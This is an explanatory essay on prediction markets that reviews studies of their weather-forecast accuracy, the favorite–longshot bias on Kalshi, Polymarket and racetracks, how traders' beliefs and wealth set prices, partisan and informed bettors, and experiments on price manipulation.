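The risk premium on an ordinary temperature contract should be close to zero, because few traders are much richer or poorer when Chicago is two degrees warmer than expected. The market also competes with much stronger forecasts than in economics. Weather agencies run physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, then use statistics to correct the simulations' usual errors at each weather station.

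*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi prices with six official forecasts for seven US cities, over 7,590 city-days between January 2022 and August 2026. The most accurate official forecast was the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service makes by combining and correcting many weather models. The table shows root-mean-square errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

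| Forecast | 11 a.m. Eastern, day before | Evening before | Morning of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's average | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| National Blend of Models | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.12 |
| LAMP (statistical, uses local readings) | 2.83 | 2.63 | 2.19 |
| Weather Service forecast edited by people | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| European Centre's physics model, corrected | 3.31 | 3.16 | 2.68 |
| Regression on all six forecasts | 2.45 | 2.25 | 1.90 |

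Kalshi's errors were 10–11% smaller than those of the National Blend. The lead was largest where the weather was hard to predict, and it disappeared in Miami. Traders can read all the official forecasts before they bet, so the market should beat any one of them. The regression in the last row is a better comparison because it combines the six forecasts, using weights fitted only to earlier days. On the days when the regression was available, Kalshi's error the morning before was 2.38 degrees, which was 0.07 degrees, or 3%, smaller than the regression's.

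Even that small lead may partly reflect how Crosier assembled the data. LAMP comes out every hour, but the archive keeps only four forecasts a day, so the evening comparison used one that was four hours old. Kalshi's lead over the regression was also largest in the evening, at 4.3%. Crosier excluded 14% of the observations because trading was too thin. Including them reduces the lead to between 0.7% and 3.2%, depending on the time of day, and by the morning of the day being forecast, the lead could be due to chance. No public forecast here beats the market overall, but a sensible combination of free forecasts can come very close.

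Crosier argues that the National Blend slowly publishes what traders already know, since its updates move toward the market about four times as far as the market moves toward them. This is good evidence that traders aren't just copying the latest official number. But most of the disagreement remains, since the National Blend has closed only about 15% of its gap with the market by its final update.

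In *Prediction markets might already be the best source for today's weather forecast*, Brown (2026) also reported early results in which prices on the exchange ForecastEx were more accurate than LAMP. Brown works for Interactive Brokers, which offers these contracts. By Crosier's account, Brown's later study of 24 locations over seven months found that the market outperformed all 20 individual forecasts, but beat a combination of them by much less.

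#### Overpriced favorites

A market can have the best average forecast and still misprice individual contracts. Suppose the market's average is right, but traders act as if the typical error is 1.5 degrees when it is 1.9. A contract on the two-degree range around the average will then cost about 50 cents and pay out only 40% of the time.

*Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 8.5 million trades on daily high temperatures in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. Contracts below 10 cents were slightly overpriced between 48 and 30 hours before the day's peak temperature, by about 0.9 cents at 48 hours. In the last 12 hours, the larger error was among favorites. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents cost about 10 cents too much. Le also found that Kalshi's short-term weather prices were too extreme.

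Some of the late error could come from measuring time back from the peak, a problem similar to the one with late hockey trades. If "peak" means the actual hour of the day's maximum rather than the usual hour, a trade counts only if the temperature has yet to peak. The range that holds the highest reading so far may well lose in that case, because the temperature may rise above it. This is less likely to explain an error six hours earlier.

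Qiu and Qiu tested two ways to profit from the mispricing on July data they had not used to find it. Buying NO against the late favorites returned 51% after fees, but with only 184 trades, the 95% interval ran from 2% to 103%. Buying NO against the early longshots won 97.8% of the time and still lost 0.2%, because the few losses outweighed the many small gains. Both tests used average trade prices and ignored the bid–ask spread, so a real trader would probably have done worse.

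They also fitted a smooth curve that converted prices into corrected probabilities. Across all the contracts in July, it improved the average log score by only 0.0006, which was not significant. Most cheap and mid-priced contracts were already close to calibrated, and there were too few expensive ones to affect the average much.

Qiu and Qiu found a biased price, but they did not score any official forecast against the market, so their results don't show that a weather model outperforms it. They plan to make that comparison using public forecasts that give a probability for each temperature range. Crosier's comparison doesn't answer the question because it scores only the average temperature implied by prices. A weather model with a slightly less accurate average could still give better probabilities if it estimated uncertainty more accurately than traders do.

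## Why cheap contracts on unlikely events are overpriced

The favorite–longshot bias has two definitions. In terms of probabilities, contracts on unlikely events pay out less often than their prices imply, while contracts on likely events pay out more often. In terms of returns, buyers of cheap contracts earn less per dollar than buyers of expensive ones. If a contract costs p dollars and its true chance of paying out is t, then

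average return = (t − p) / p

A buyer who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 49 cents loses 2% on average, while one who pays 2 cents for a contract worth 1 cent loses 50%. The Brier score penalizes these 1-cent errors equally, but the log score penalizes the second about 15 times as much as the first.

A group of cheap contracts can be overpriced under one definition but not the other. Suppose half of them cost 1 cent and pay out 0.8% of the time, and the other half cost 8 cents and pay out 8.6% of the time. On average, they pay out 0.2 percentage points more often than their prices imply, so they don't look overpriced. But the average returns on the two halves are −20% and +7.5%, so someone who put the same amount of money into each contract would lose about 6%.

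### Losses on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. They used the last price before each contract closed and, where possible, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Every trade had a YES price and a NO price.

Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average. The losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The average return across all contracts, before fees, was −20%. This average can be negative even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because it counts contracts equally, whatever their price. Suppose YES costs 5 cents, NO costs 95 cents, and YES wins 3% of the time. On average, a YES buyer loses 2 cents, or 40%, and a NO buyer gains 2 cents, or about 2%, so the average return is −19%.

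Kalshi's pricing rules probably account for some of the 60% loss. Traders had to set prices in whole cents, so a contract with a 0.2% chance of paying $1 could not cost less than 1 cent. A buyer at that price would lose 80% on average. The study does not separate this effect from traders' mistakes.

Takers lost 31% on average, including fees, and makers lost 10%. Takers accept the worse of the two available prices, and during this period they also paid all the fees. They bought 57% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less. But makers lost money on cheap contracts too, so takers' impatience cannot fully explain the overpricing.

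Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why professional investors hadn't competed this profit away: too little money was on offer in most contracts, the return on a single contract was very risky (a standard deviation of 33%), and perhaps nobody had noticed the pattern.

### A model with slightly wrong beliefs

To explain these losses, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about the chance of an event and are slightly wrong on average. If the true chance is t, the average belief is

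t + β(0.5 − t)

and individual beliefs follow a bell curve around it with standard deviation σ. When β is above zero, people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Each trader buys one contract and can either take the best available price or post a better one, which finds a partner with probability θ. The authors chose β = 0.09, σ = 0.107 and θ = 0.6 to match the returns of makers and takers at different prices.

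For an event with a true chance of 5%, the average belief is then about 9%. In the model, the best asking price for YES is about 10.7 cents and the best bid is about 7.2 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 20% expects to make 8.6 cents by taking the 10.7-cent offer, after a fee of 0.7 cents. The same trader expects a bid at 7.2 cents to make 12.8 cents if it is matched, but only 7.7 cents on average because it may not be, and so takes the offer. A trader who believes the chance is 12% expects to make more by posting a bid. Since the contract is worth only 5 cents, buyers who take the offer lose 56% on average, and buyers whose bids are matched lose about 30%.

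Disagreement alone cannot produce this result. If β is zero and the other values stay the same, makers buy the same contract for about 3 cents and make a large profit. The model would then predict that makers earn their highest returns on the cheapest contracts, the opposite of what happened on Kalshi. In the best-fitting versions of the model, β was always between 0.06 and 0.12.

These results show that a small error in beliefs is enough to produce large losses, but not that it caused the losses observed. The model leaves out insiders and traders who enjoy betting on long shots, so its estimate of β could include the effects of both. The model is also crude at low probabilities. When the true chance is 5%, the bell curve gives about a fifth of traders a belief below zero, and these traders make up nearly all the takers who buy NO.

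### Too much demand for YES

Traders may also overpay for YES however likely the event is. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to compare contracts about a single company or person with contracts about economic data, market indexes or asset prices. In the single-company and single-person contracts, YES was overpriced across the entire price range, including around 50 cents. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in the other group, mostly by holding NO until resolution.

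Jonathan Becker had already described this pattern on Kalshi and called it an "optimism tax" on takers. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Becker found the strongest effects in sports and entertainment.

Traders' preference for YES can look like a favorite–longshot bias. More contracts end in NO than in YES, so cheap contracts are more often YES, and anything that raises YES prices makes longshots look overpriced. Cheap NO contracts help separate the two explanations. A 5-cent NO should be overpriced if traders overestimate small chances, but underpriced if they simply prefer YES.

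The yearly results from Bürgi and colleagues suggest a shift toward the second pattern. They fitted a line to the average profit on YES contracts at each price:

profit in cents = a + b × price in cents

Over the whole period, a was −1.74 and b was 0.034, so a 5-cent YES was worth about 3.4 cents and a 95-cent YES about 96.5 cents. The paper reports some evidence that the bias is weakening, because b fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025. But b has not declined steadily, since it was also low in 2022, at 0.023, before rising again.

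Their estimates also imply that cheap YES contracts did not become better value. The line puts the average loss on a 5-cent YES at 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. But the estimated average profit on a 95-cent YES fell from 2.8 cents to 0.1 cents, so 5-cent NO contracts went from badly overpriced to roughly fair. Kalshi began offering sports contracts in January 2025, and the new mix could explain part of the change.

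### Three averages on Polymarket

The largest study of the bias covers 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it to resolution, before fees. For purchases below 10 cents, they got three different answers:

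| How they averaged | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All dollars pooled | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election. An invented example shows how the sign can change. Suppose there are 20 small events with one cheap contract each, and one big election with 20 cheap contracts on minor candidates. Every contract costs 4 cents, so a winner returns 25 times the stake. Buyers spend $10 on each contract in the small events and $100 on each minor candidate. One contract in the small events wins, and all 20 minor candidates lose to the favorite.

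- Counting each event equally, the small events return 25% on average and the election returns −100%, for an overall average of +19%.
- Counting each contract equally, one winner in 40 returns 25 times the stake, for an average of −37.5%.
- Pooling the dollars, buyers spent $2,200 and got back $250, a return of −89%.

The real data have both features of this example. Returns were lower on events with many contracts, which lowered the contract average, and on events that attracted the most longshot money, which lowered the pooled average.

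The example also shows why the pooled estimate is so uncertain. If one of the 20 minor candidates had won, the pooled return would have been +25% instead of −89%. Polymarket buyers spent $274 million on contracts priced below 10 cents, at an average price of 1.17 cents, so a few surprising results in popular events could change the total a lot. The 19% loss is the best estimate of what longshot buyers lost per dollar, but it is weak evidence that they would lose in another period.

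The contract average is the most useful of the three for someone reading prices as probabilities, and it is also the one where the two definitions disagree. Contracts below 10 cents lost 6.3% but paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, much like the invented group at the start of this section. The event average showed a gain only at very low prices. With the cutoff raised to 20 cents, all three averages showed losses. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned between 0.3% and 0.8% on all three measures.

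The results also depend on the subject. The table shows returns below 10 cents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Category | Each contract counts equally | All dollars pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% (−23 to −9) | −46% (−68 to −24) |
| Crypto | −15% (−18 to −12) | −13% (−20 to −5) |
| Culture | −26% (−36 to −17) | −19% (−43 to +6) |
| Tech | −21% (−36 to −6) | −19% (−42 to +4) |
| Finance | −3% (−11 to +6) | −72% (−93 to −51) |
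| Weather | −25% (−32 to −18) | +25% (+2 to +47) |
| Sports | +2% (−1 to +6) | +18% (−75 to +111) |

Politics and crypto contracts show the bias on both measures. Sports contracts show no sign of it, although they made up more than half of all resolved contracts.

### Love of risk or misjudged chances

Economists have argued about the cause of the bias since Richard Griffith described it at American racetracks in 1949. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61%.

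Two theories could explain these losses. At 100/1, a bettor breaks even if the horse wins about 1% of the time, but horses at those odds won only about 0.4% of the time. Bettors might know this and accept the loss because they love risk and want a chance at a large payout. Or they might care only about expected profit and mistake a 0.4% chance of winning for a 1% chance. Either theory can explain any pattern of returns on single horses.

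Snowberg and Wolfers separated the theories by looking at combination bets, such as an exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose bettors pay 2 cents for a 1% chance of $1 on a single horse, but a fair 10 cents for a 10% chance. An exacta made up of two 10% chances wins 1% of the time. If bettors love risk, they should pay 2 cents for it, as they do for any other 1% chance. If they instead misjudge small chances and consider the horses one at a time, they should pay 1 cent, because they judge each 10% chance correctly.

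The table compares both predictions with actual prices.

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged chances | Share of bets where misjudged chances came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (first two, in order) | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella (first two, either order) | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta (first three, in order) | 100% | 57% | 71% |

Misjudgment did better than love of risk for all three bets, but it still did poorly on trifectas, with an average error of 57%. The result also depends on bettors judging the horses one at a time. If they misjudged the combined 1% chance directly, they would pay 2 cents, the same as someone who loves risk. So the study is evidence against both love of risk and the simplest version of misjudged chances.

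Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether love of risk explains the overpricing by following individual accounts. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. They lost 22%, while other buyers lost 20%. The researchers conclude that no distinct group of longshot lovers bears the losses. But everyone who buys at an inflated price should lose at about the same rate, so similar losses don't rule out longshot lovers as the cause of the inflated price. The source of the money is stronger evidence against the theory, since nearly three quarters of it came from accounts without this strong taste.

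Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. The least experienced fifth of accounts lost 38% on longshots, and the most experienced fifth still lost 22%.

The Polymarket data also fit poorly with the explanation that traders misjudge chances. Prices were least accurate in the middle of the range. Contracts at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was never more than about half a point. In the Kalshi model, by contrast, average beliefs are furthest from the truth for very unlikely and very likely events. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a 1-cent contract cannot be overpriced by more than 1 cent. But that limit doesn't explain the difference at 8 or 9 cents, where the model implies errors of several points.

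### Misleading odds and private tips

Racetrack bettors may misjudge horses' chances because of odds the track publishes. American tracks print "morning-line" odds, which are an official's guess at how the betting will go and don't affect payouts. *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2018) compared these odds with the results of 30,631 races. Horses listed at 30/1 won about 1% of the time, though those odds imply about a 3% chance. Horses listed at even odds won nearly two races in three.

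Many bettors seem to believe the track's printed odds, called the morning line. Better-informed bettors then bet on the favorites in the last few minutes, which reduces the mispricing. They stop when the remaining profit no longer covers the track's cut, so some of the bias remains. Green and colleagues found no bias at some of the tracks whose printed odds were accurate. They argue that the other tracks mislead bettors on purpose because the late bets bring in extra revenue, but they had too few tracks to test which kinds of tracks print misleading odds. The theory can't explain the bias everywhere, since Snowberg and Wolfers found the same bias in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds, and Kalshi publishes no morning line.

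The bias can arise even if nobody misjudges anything. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) considers bettors who each have some private information and bet at the same time. In a race between two evenly matched horses, for example, 25 bettors might each get an independent tip that is right 60% of the time and bet $1 on the horse they were tipped. If 15 choose one horse and 10 choose the other, the pool implies a 60% chance for the favorite. But the favorite has five more tips than the other horse, and each extra tip multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5 (60/40), so its true chance is 88%. The bettors would have backed the favorite more heavily if they had known how the others were betting, but they see the final odds only after betting closes.

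With fewer bettors, the bias can vanish or reverse. If five people split 3–2, the pool and the tips both imply a 60% chance, but if they split 4–1, the pool implies 80% when the true chance is 77%. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) shows more generally that the direction and size of the bias depend on how much private information bettors have relative to noise, and that this ratio is related to the number of bettors.

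This explanation suits racetracks better than prediction markets, where traders see the price change and can trade again. The evidence from trading volume is also mixed. On Polymarket, longshot buyers lost 29% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three quarters, which fits the explanation. But on Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the least-traded fifth of contracts.

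In the early 1990s, Hyun Song Shin showed that a bookmaker who fears bettors with inside information will offer worse odds on longshots, because a single informed bet on a longshot can be very costly. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) reaches a similar result without insiders, by assuming that bookmakers are cautious and customers disagree about the chances. Neither model applies directly to an exchange, where many market makers compete and no single one sets the odds.

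### Fees and collateral

Fees could keep longshots overpriced by discouraging people from betting against them. But fees don't seem to be essential, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses on Polymarket contracts that had no fee. With each contract counted equally, those without a fee lost 5% and those with a fee lost 13%. With the dollars pooled, contracts without a fee lost 21%, while those with a fee gained 10%.

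On Kalshi, the taker's fee for a 5-cent contract was about 7% of the price, far too little to account for a 60% loss. Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, even though they paid no fee during that period.

Collateral is the money a trader must put up to take the other side. Selling YES on all three candidates in a race normally takes $3, or $1 for each pair of YES and NO contracts. For some events, Polymarket requires only $1 for the whole set because only one candidate can win. If a shortage of cash kept longshots overpriced, their buyers should lose less in these events, but they lost more. They lost 8% compared with 6% when each contract counted equally, and 26% compared with 10% when all the dollars were pooled. The two groups contain different events, so this doesn't mean that lower collateral makes prices worse.

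Neither test measures the cost of locking up money until a contract resolves. Contracts are more overpriced the further they are from resolution, and this cost is a plausible reason when resolution is months away. It can't explain much of the loss on Kalshi, because every price in the study came from a contract's last ten days.

### Markets without the bias

Studies of more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan found no favorite–longshot bias. Green and colleagues point out that Hong Kong's race cards don't print morning-line odds. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz found no bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets either. On Intrade, longshots were overpriced well before a contract closed but not near the end.

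Bettors sometimes overpay for favorites instead. Moshrefi cites studies that found this in betting on American baseball and hockey games. On Polymarket's temperature contracts, Qiu and Qiu found that longshots were overpriced a day or two ahead and favorites were overpriced in the final hours.

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a fixed human tendency to overestimate small chances, especially since Polymarket's political longshots lose heavily and its sports longshots don't. This difference may exist because traders can check sports contracts against bookmakers' odds, while many contracts on politics or celebrities have no comparable outside estimate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also mention that the price of a cheap contract may reflect the beliefs of the few people most eager to buy it, who differ from one contract to the next. This explanation fits their results, but they could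 not test it.

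## Whose beliefs set the price: partisan bettors, large traders and the informed few

The price in a prediction market depends on what each trader believes, how much money they have and how much risk they accept. A rich trader can therefore pull the price away from what most traders believe. This makes the price more accurate if that trader knows more than the others and less accurate if not.

### From beliefs and budgets to a price

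*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models risk-neutral traders who stake their whole budget on whichever side they think is too cheap. Suppose each trader has $60 and a YES contract costs 60 cents. Those who think the chance is above 60% each buy 100 YES contracts, and those who think it is lower each buy 150 NO contracts at 40 cents. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so there must be three YES buyers for every two NO buyers. A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of traders believe the chance is above 60%.

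The 60-cent price doesn't show how far above or below 60% the traders' beliefs are. If the YES buyers all believe the chance is just over 60% and the NO buyers all believe it is zero, the average belief is about 36%. If the YES buyers are all certain and the NO buyers all believe the chance is just under 60%, the average is about 84%. Likewise, a price of 5 cents is consistent with any average belief from 0.25% to 9.75%, so the highest possible average is 39 times the lowest.

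The economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) replied that supporters of these markets had never claimed that the price measures average belief, only that it predicts well. Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. The reply is fair, but Manski's result shows that a price can be far from the average opinion of well-informed people, which removes one easy explanation for why prices should predict well.

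Most people don't bet everything they have. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that caution usually brings the price close to the average belief. In the simplest case, traders have log utility and follow the Kelly criterion. At a price of p, a trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q then buys

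y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

YES contracts, or NO contracts if this number is negative. Demand is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. The two sides balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief:

p = Σ yᵢqᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Bürgi and colleagues note that later work, within the family of utility functions used for the profitability test, found no other level of caution that makes the price exactly equal the average belief. But the gap between the two is usually small. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief unless traders were indifferent to risk.

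#### Two camps

Suppose 100 optimists have $6,000 each and believe an event has an 80% chance, while 300 skeptics have $2,000 each and believe it has a 40% chance. The average belief is 50%. Each camp has $600,000 in total, so with log utility the price is midway between the two beliefs, at 60 cents. Each optimist stakes half their money on 5,000 YES contracts, and each skeptic stakes a third of theirs on 1,667 NO contracts. If the same people staked everything, as in Manski's model, the price would be 50 cents.

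If one trader with $400,000 who is certain that the event will happen joins the market, the price rises to 70 cents. Cautious newcomers who believe the chance is 60% will bet against this trader, but less and less as the price approaches 60 cents. Even if they bring $4.8 million, three times as much as the traders already in the market have combined, the price falls only to 62.5 cents.

Evidence on actual beliefs is scarce. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared market prices with 1.4 million probability estimates from a free contest on American football games and found that prices were close to the contestants' average. Where the two differed, prices were further from 50 cents, as the theory predicts when traders are more cautious than log utility implies. But the contestants were not the traders, and their estimates could not show whether richer traders had different beliefs from poorer ones.

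### Slow reactions to news

Limited money can also make prices react too little to news, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2015. If everyone stakes the same budget and beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the market would open at 50 cents. Suppose that just before trading starts, a poll comes out with a result that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Everyone agrees on this and doubles their odds, so a trader who put the chance at 50% now puts it at 67%, but the market opens at only 59 cents.

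The price can't reach 67 cents because a fixed budget buys fewer YES contracts as their price rises. At 67 cents, $60 buys 90 YES contracts or 180 NO contracts. If half the traders still chose each side, there would be twice as many NO contracts as YES contracts. The price has to be low enough to attract more YES buyers, and it settles where a trader whose original estimate was 41% is undecided between YES and NO.

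If the trader who started at 50% was right, the price is now 8 cents too low. A statistical model with the same starting point could apply Bayes' theorem to the poll and get 67%, since it isn't limited by a budget. The same error leaves prices too close to 50 cents, so it is another possible cause of the favorite–longshot bias. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the effect grows with disagreement among traders and can also occur without fixed budgets if people take more risk as they get richer.

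Not every market fits this theory, since traders in the 2024 presidential market seem to have overreacted to news.

### Partisan bettors

In the first Iowa market, on the 1988 presidential election, traders tended to hold contracts on the candidate they supported. Robert Forsythe and his colleagues, who ran the market, reported in 1992 that supporters of the two candidates also interpreted the debates differently. A small group of active traders, who regularly posted offers near the market price, showed little of this bias and earned higher returns. They may have kept the price accurate despite the other traders' bias.

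Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, traced every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. Among accounts that traded Barack Obama or Mitt Romney contracts, 87% never switched sides and another 7% strongly favored one candidate. Traders who neither strongly favored a candidate nor exploited price inconsistencies supplied only 15% of the volume.

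Wishful thinking is a plausible explanation for why some traders never switched sides. In 1980, more than 80% of each main presidential candidate's supporters expected their candidate to win. But more than half of the Intrade accounts made fewer than ten trades and 12% made only one, so many people had little opportunity to switch. A trader who correctly thought that Obama contracts were underpriced throughout the campaign would not have switched either.

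#### The Romney bettor of 2012

One Intrade account lost $6.9 million betting on Romney. It supplied about a quarter of the money bet on him over the whole campaign and a third in the last two weeks. In the final months, Obama's price was usually 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair.

On election day, this trader offered to sell tens of thousands of Obama contracts at about 70% of their payout and to buy a similar number of Romney contracts at just under 30%. Obama's price on Intrade could not rise further until other traders had accepted all these offers. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes, and Obama's price barely moved on Intrade while it rose on Betfair. At about 9 p.m. Eastern time, as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, the trader withdrew, and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

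Rothschild and Sethi think the trader probably wanted to make Romney look competitive to sustain donations, morale and turnout. They consider hedging unlikely because stock prices weren't moving with the candidates' chances in a way that would have made the bets useful insurance. Someone who sincerely thought Romney was underpriced should have bought on Betfair, where he was cheaper. But Betfair was harder for Americans to use, so they can't rule out a sincere bet.

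Despite this trader, Rothschild and Sethi judge that Intrade's forecasts were about as good as sophisticated poll averages that year. One possible reason is that people with worse probabilities tend to lose money to people with better ones. In the two-camp example, the optimists' share of the money would rise from half to two thirds if the event happened. But this process needs many events, and a presidential election happens only once every four years. A trader with a large outside fortune can also replace their losses.

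#### Trump contracts after the 2020 election

Partisan betting is easier to recognize once the result is known. After news organizations had called the 2020 election, PredictIt's prices still implied a 14% chance that Donald Trump would win Arizona, and contracts on him winning the presidency stayed at around 10 cents on several exchanges for weeks.

The wealth-weighted formula gives a rough estimate that traders who were certain Trump would win Arizona needed about 13% of the money to keep the price at 14 cents, assuming everyone else put his chance at 1%. The true share was probably lower, because fees, position limits and the wait for resolution also discouraged people from betting against him.

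### The French trader of 2024

In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million of bets on Trump had moved Polymarket's price. Many observers suspected manipulation. Polymarket said that the accounts that placed the bets belonged to one French trader and that it had found no sign of attempted manipulation. The trader, who called himself Théo, later told the newspaper that he had commissioned private polls that asked people whom their neighbors would vote for, in case some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own choice. By later estimates, he made around $85 million.

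Théo did not publish the polls, so outsiders can't check his claims. The way he traded makes manipulation less likely. He reportedly split his purchases into small amounts and used several accounts to avoid pushing up the price, whereas the Romney bettor posted huge offers that held the price in place. But any rich Trump supporter would also have wanted to buy cheaply, so the way Théo traded doesn't rule out wishful thinking. Trump's victory doesn't rule it out either, because a bettor with no private information had roughly an even chance of winning the same bet.

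His bets also seem to have had a limited lasting effect. Over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's average price for Trump was at most about three points above Kalshi's. Traders active on both exchanges may have passed some of his effect on to Kalshi's price, so his total effect could have been larger than that gap.

If the polls were real, the market worked as Hayek argued markets do. One person paid for information that nobody else had, and his bets moved the price toward it. The public could see the price and the size of the bets, but could not have told from them whether he was a careful researcher or a partisan who could afford to lose $30 million.

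### The informed few

In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung tried to measure how much of Polymarket's trading is informed. The Jerusalem Post reports that they examined 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. To separate skill from luck, they compared the accounts' actual trades with trades in random directions. About 3% of accounts qualified as skilled. They tended to react first to new information and accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the correct outcome.

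Part of this finding follows from the definition of skill. An account that buys just before the price rises makes money, so it is likely both to count as skilled and to get credit for moving the price in the right direction. The better evidence is in LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, which reports that 44% of the skilled traders remained skilled in data not used to classify them. That figure should have been close to 3% if the label had reflected only luck. Large profits are a less reliable sign of skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

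The researchers also looked for insiders, flagging 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive afterwards, crypto.news reports. Each dollar these accounts traded moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as a dollar from a skilled trader. The flagged accounts traded on too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy, though insiders could matter more in particular categories, such as contracts on AI companies' product releases.

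According to Futurism's *Crowd Control*, the paper concludes that accuracy reflects "the wisdom of an informed minority, not the wisdom of crowds." The "wisdom of crowds" usually means averaging many people's independent guesses so that their errors cancel out. If averaging explained Polymarket's accuracy, ordinary traders' bets should make prices more accurate, and on this evidence they don't.

Hayek's argument still holds because it requires only that some traders know more than the rest and have money to bet. But a contract's accuracy then depends on whether those few traders are watching it, and total volume is a poor guide to that. This would help explain why Clinton and Huang found that heavily traded political contracts were no more accurate than others of the same type.

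The rest of the crowd still matters because its losses fund the informed traders' profits. Skilled accounts and the 0.1% of accounts that acted as market makers together took more than 30% of all profits. The 67% of accounts that the researchers classed as unskilled or unlucky bore the losses.

### Attempts to manipulate prices

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied trades meant to move a price without any new information behind them. In October 2004, one trader's sales drove George W. Bush's reelection contract on the exchange TradeSports from 54% to 10% of its payout within minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

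The October attack involved about $20,000, and *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, covered it. Someone who wants publicity may therefore get it even if the price recovers quickly.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied Wall Street's election betting from 1880 to 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers reported the odds. They found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, prices returned to their earlier range within days, but in state and city races some of the price change seemed to last longer. Because the study relied on accusations, it can't detect successful manipulation that nobody noticed.

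Their experiment in Iowa's 2000 presidential markets avoids that problem. One of the researchers made 11 rounds of trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which side to buy. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the markets' volume. Prices moved by about 4% on average in the first half hour, but half of that change disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. Iowa had one market on who would win the popular vote and another on vote shares. When the researcher traded in only one of them, prices in the other barely moved, which suggests that other traders didn't mistake the trades for news.

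#### Effects that last for months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, and got a different result. They randomly assigned 817 markets on the play-money site Manifold to have their price raised by 5 points, lowered by 5 points or left alone. The table shows the difference in average price between the raised and lowered groups.

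| Time after the trade | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

These were quiet markets, with 27 traders on average. The researchers excluded any that would have cost more than $2 to move, based on the rate at which users could convert play money into charitable donations. Manifold uses a formula to set prices after each trade, so a distorted price stays where it is until somebody trades. Within a week, the difference fell to 4.9 points in markets with any trading in the previous day, compared with 8.1 points in the others. It also seemed to fall faster when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, perhaps because traders could check the price against an outside estimate.

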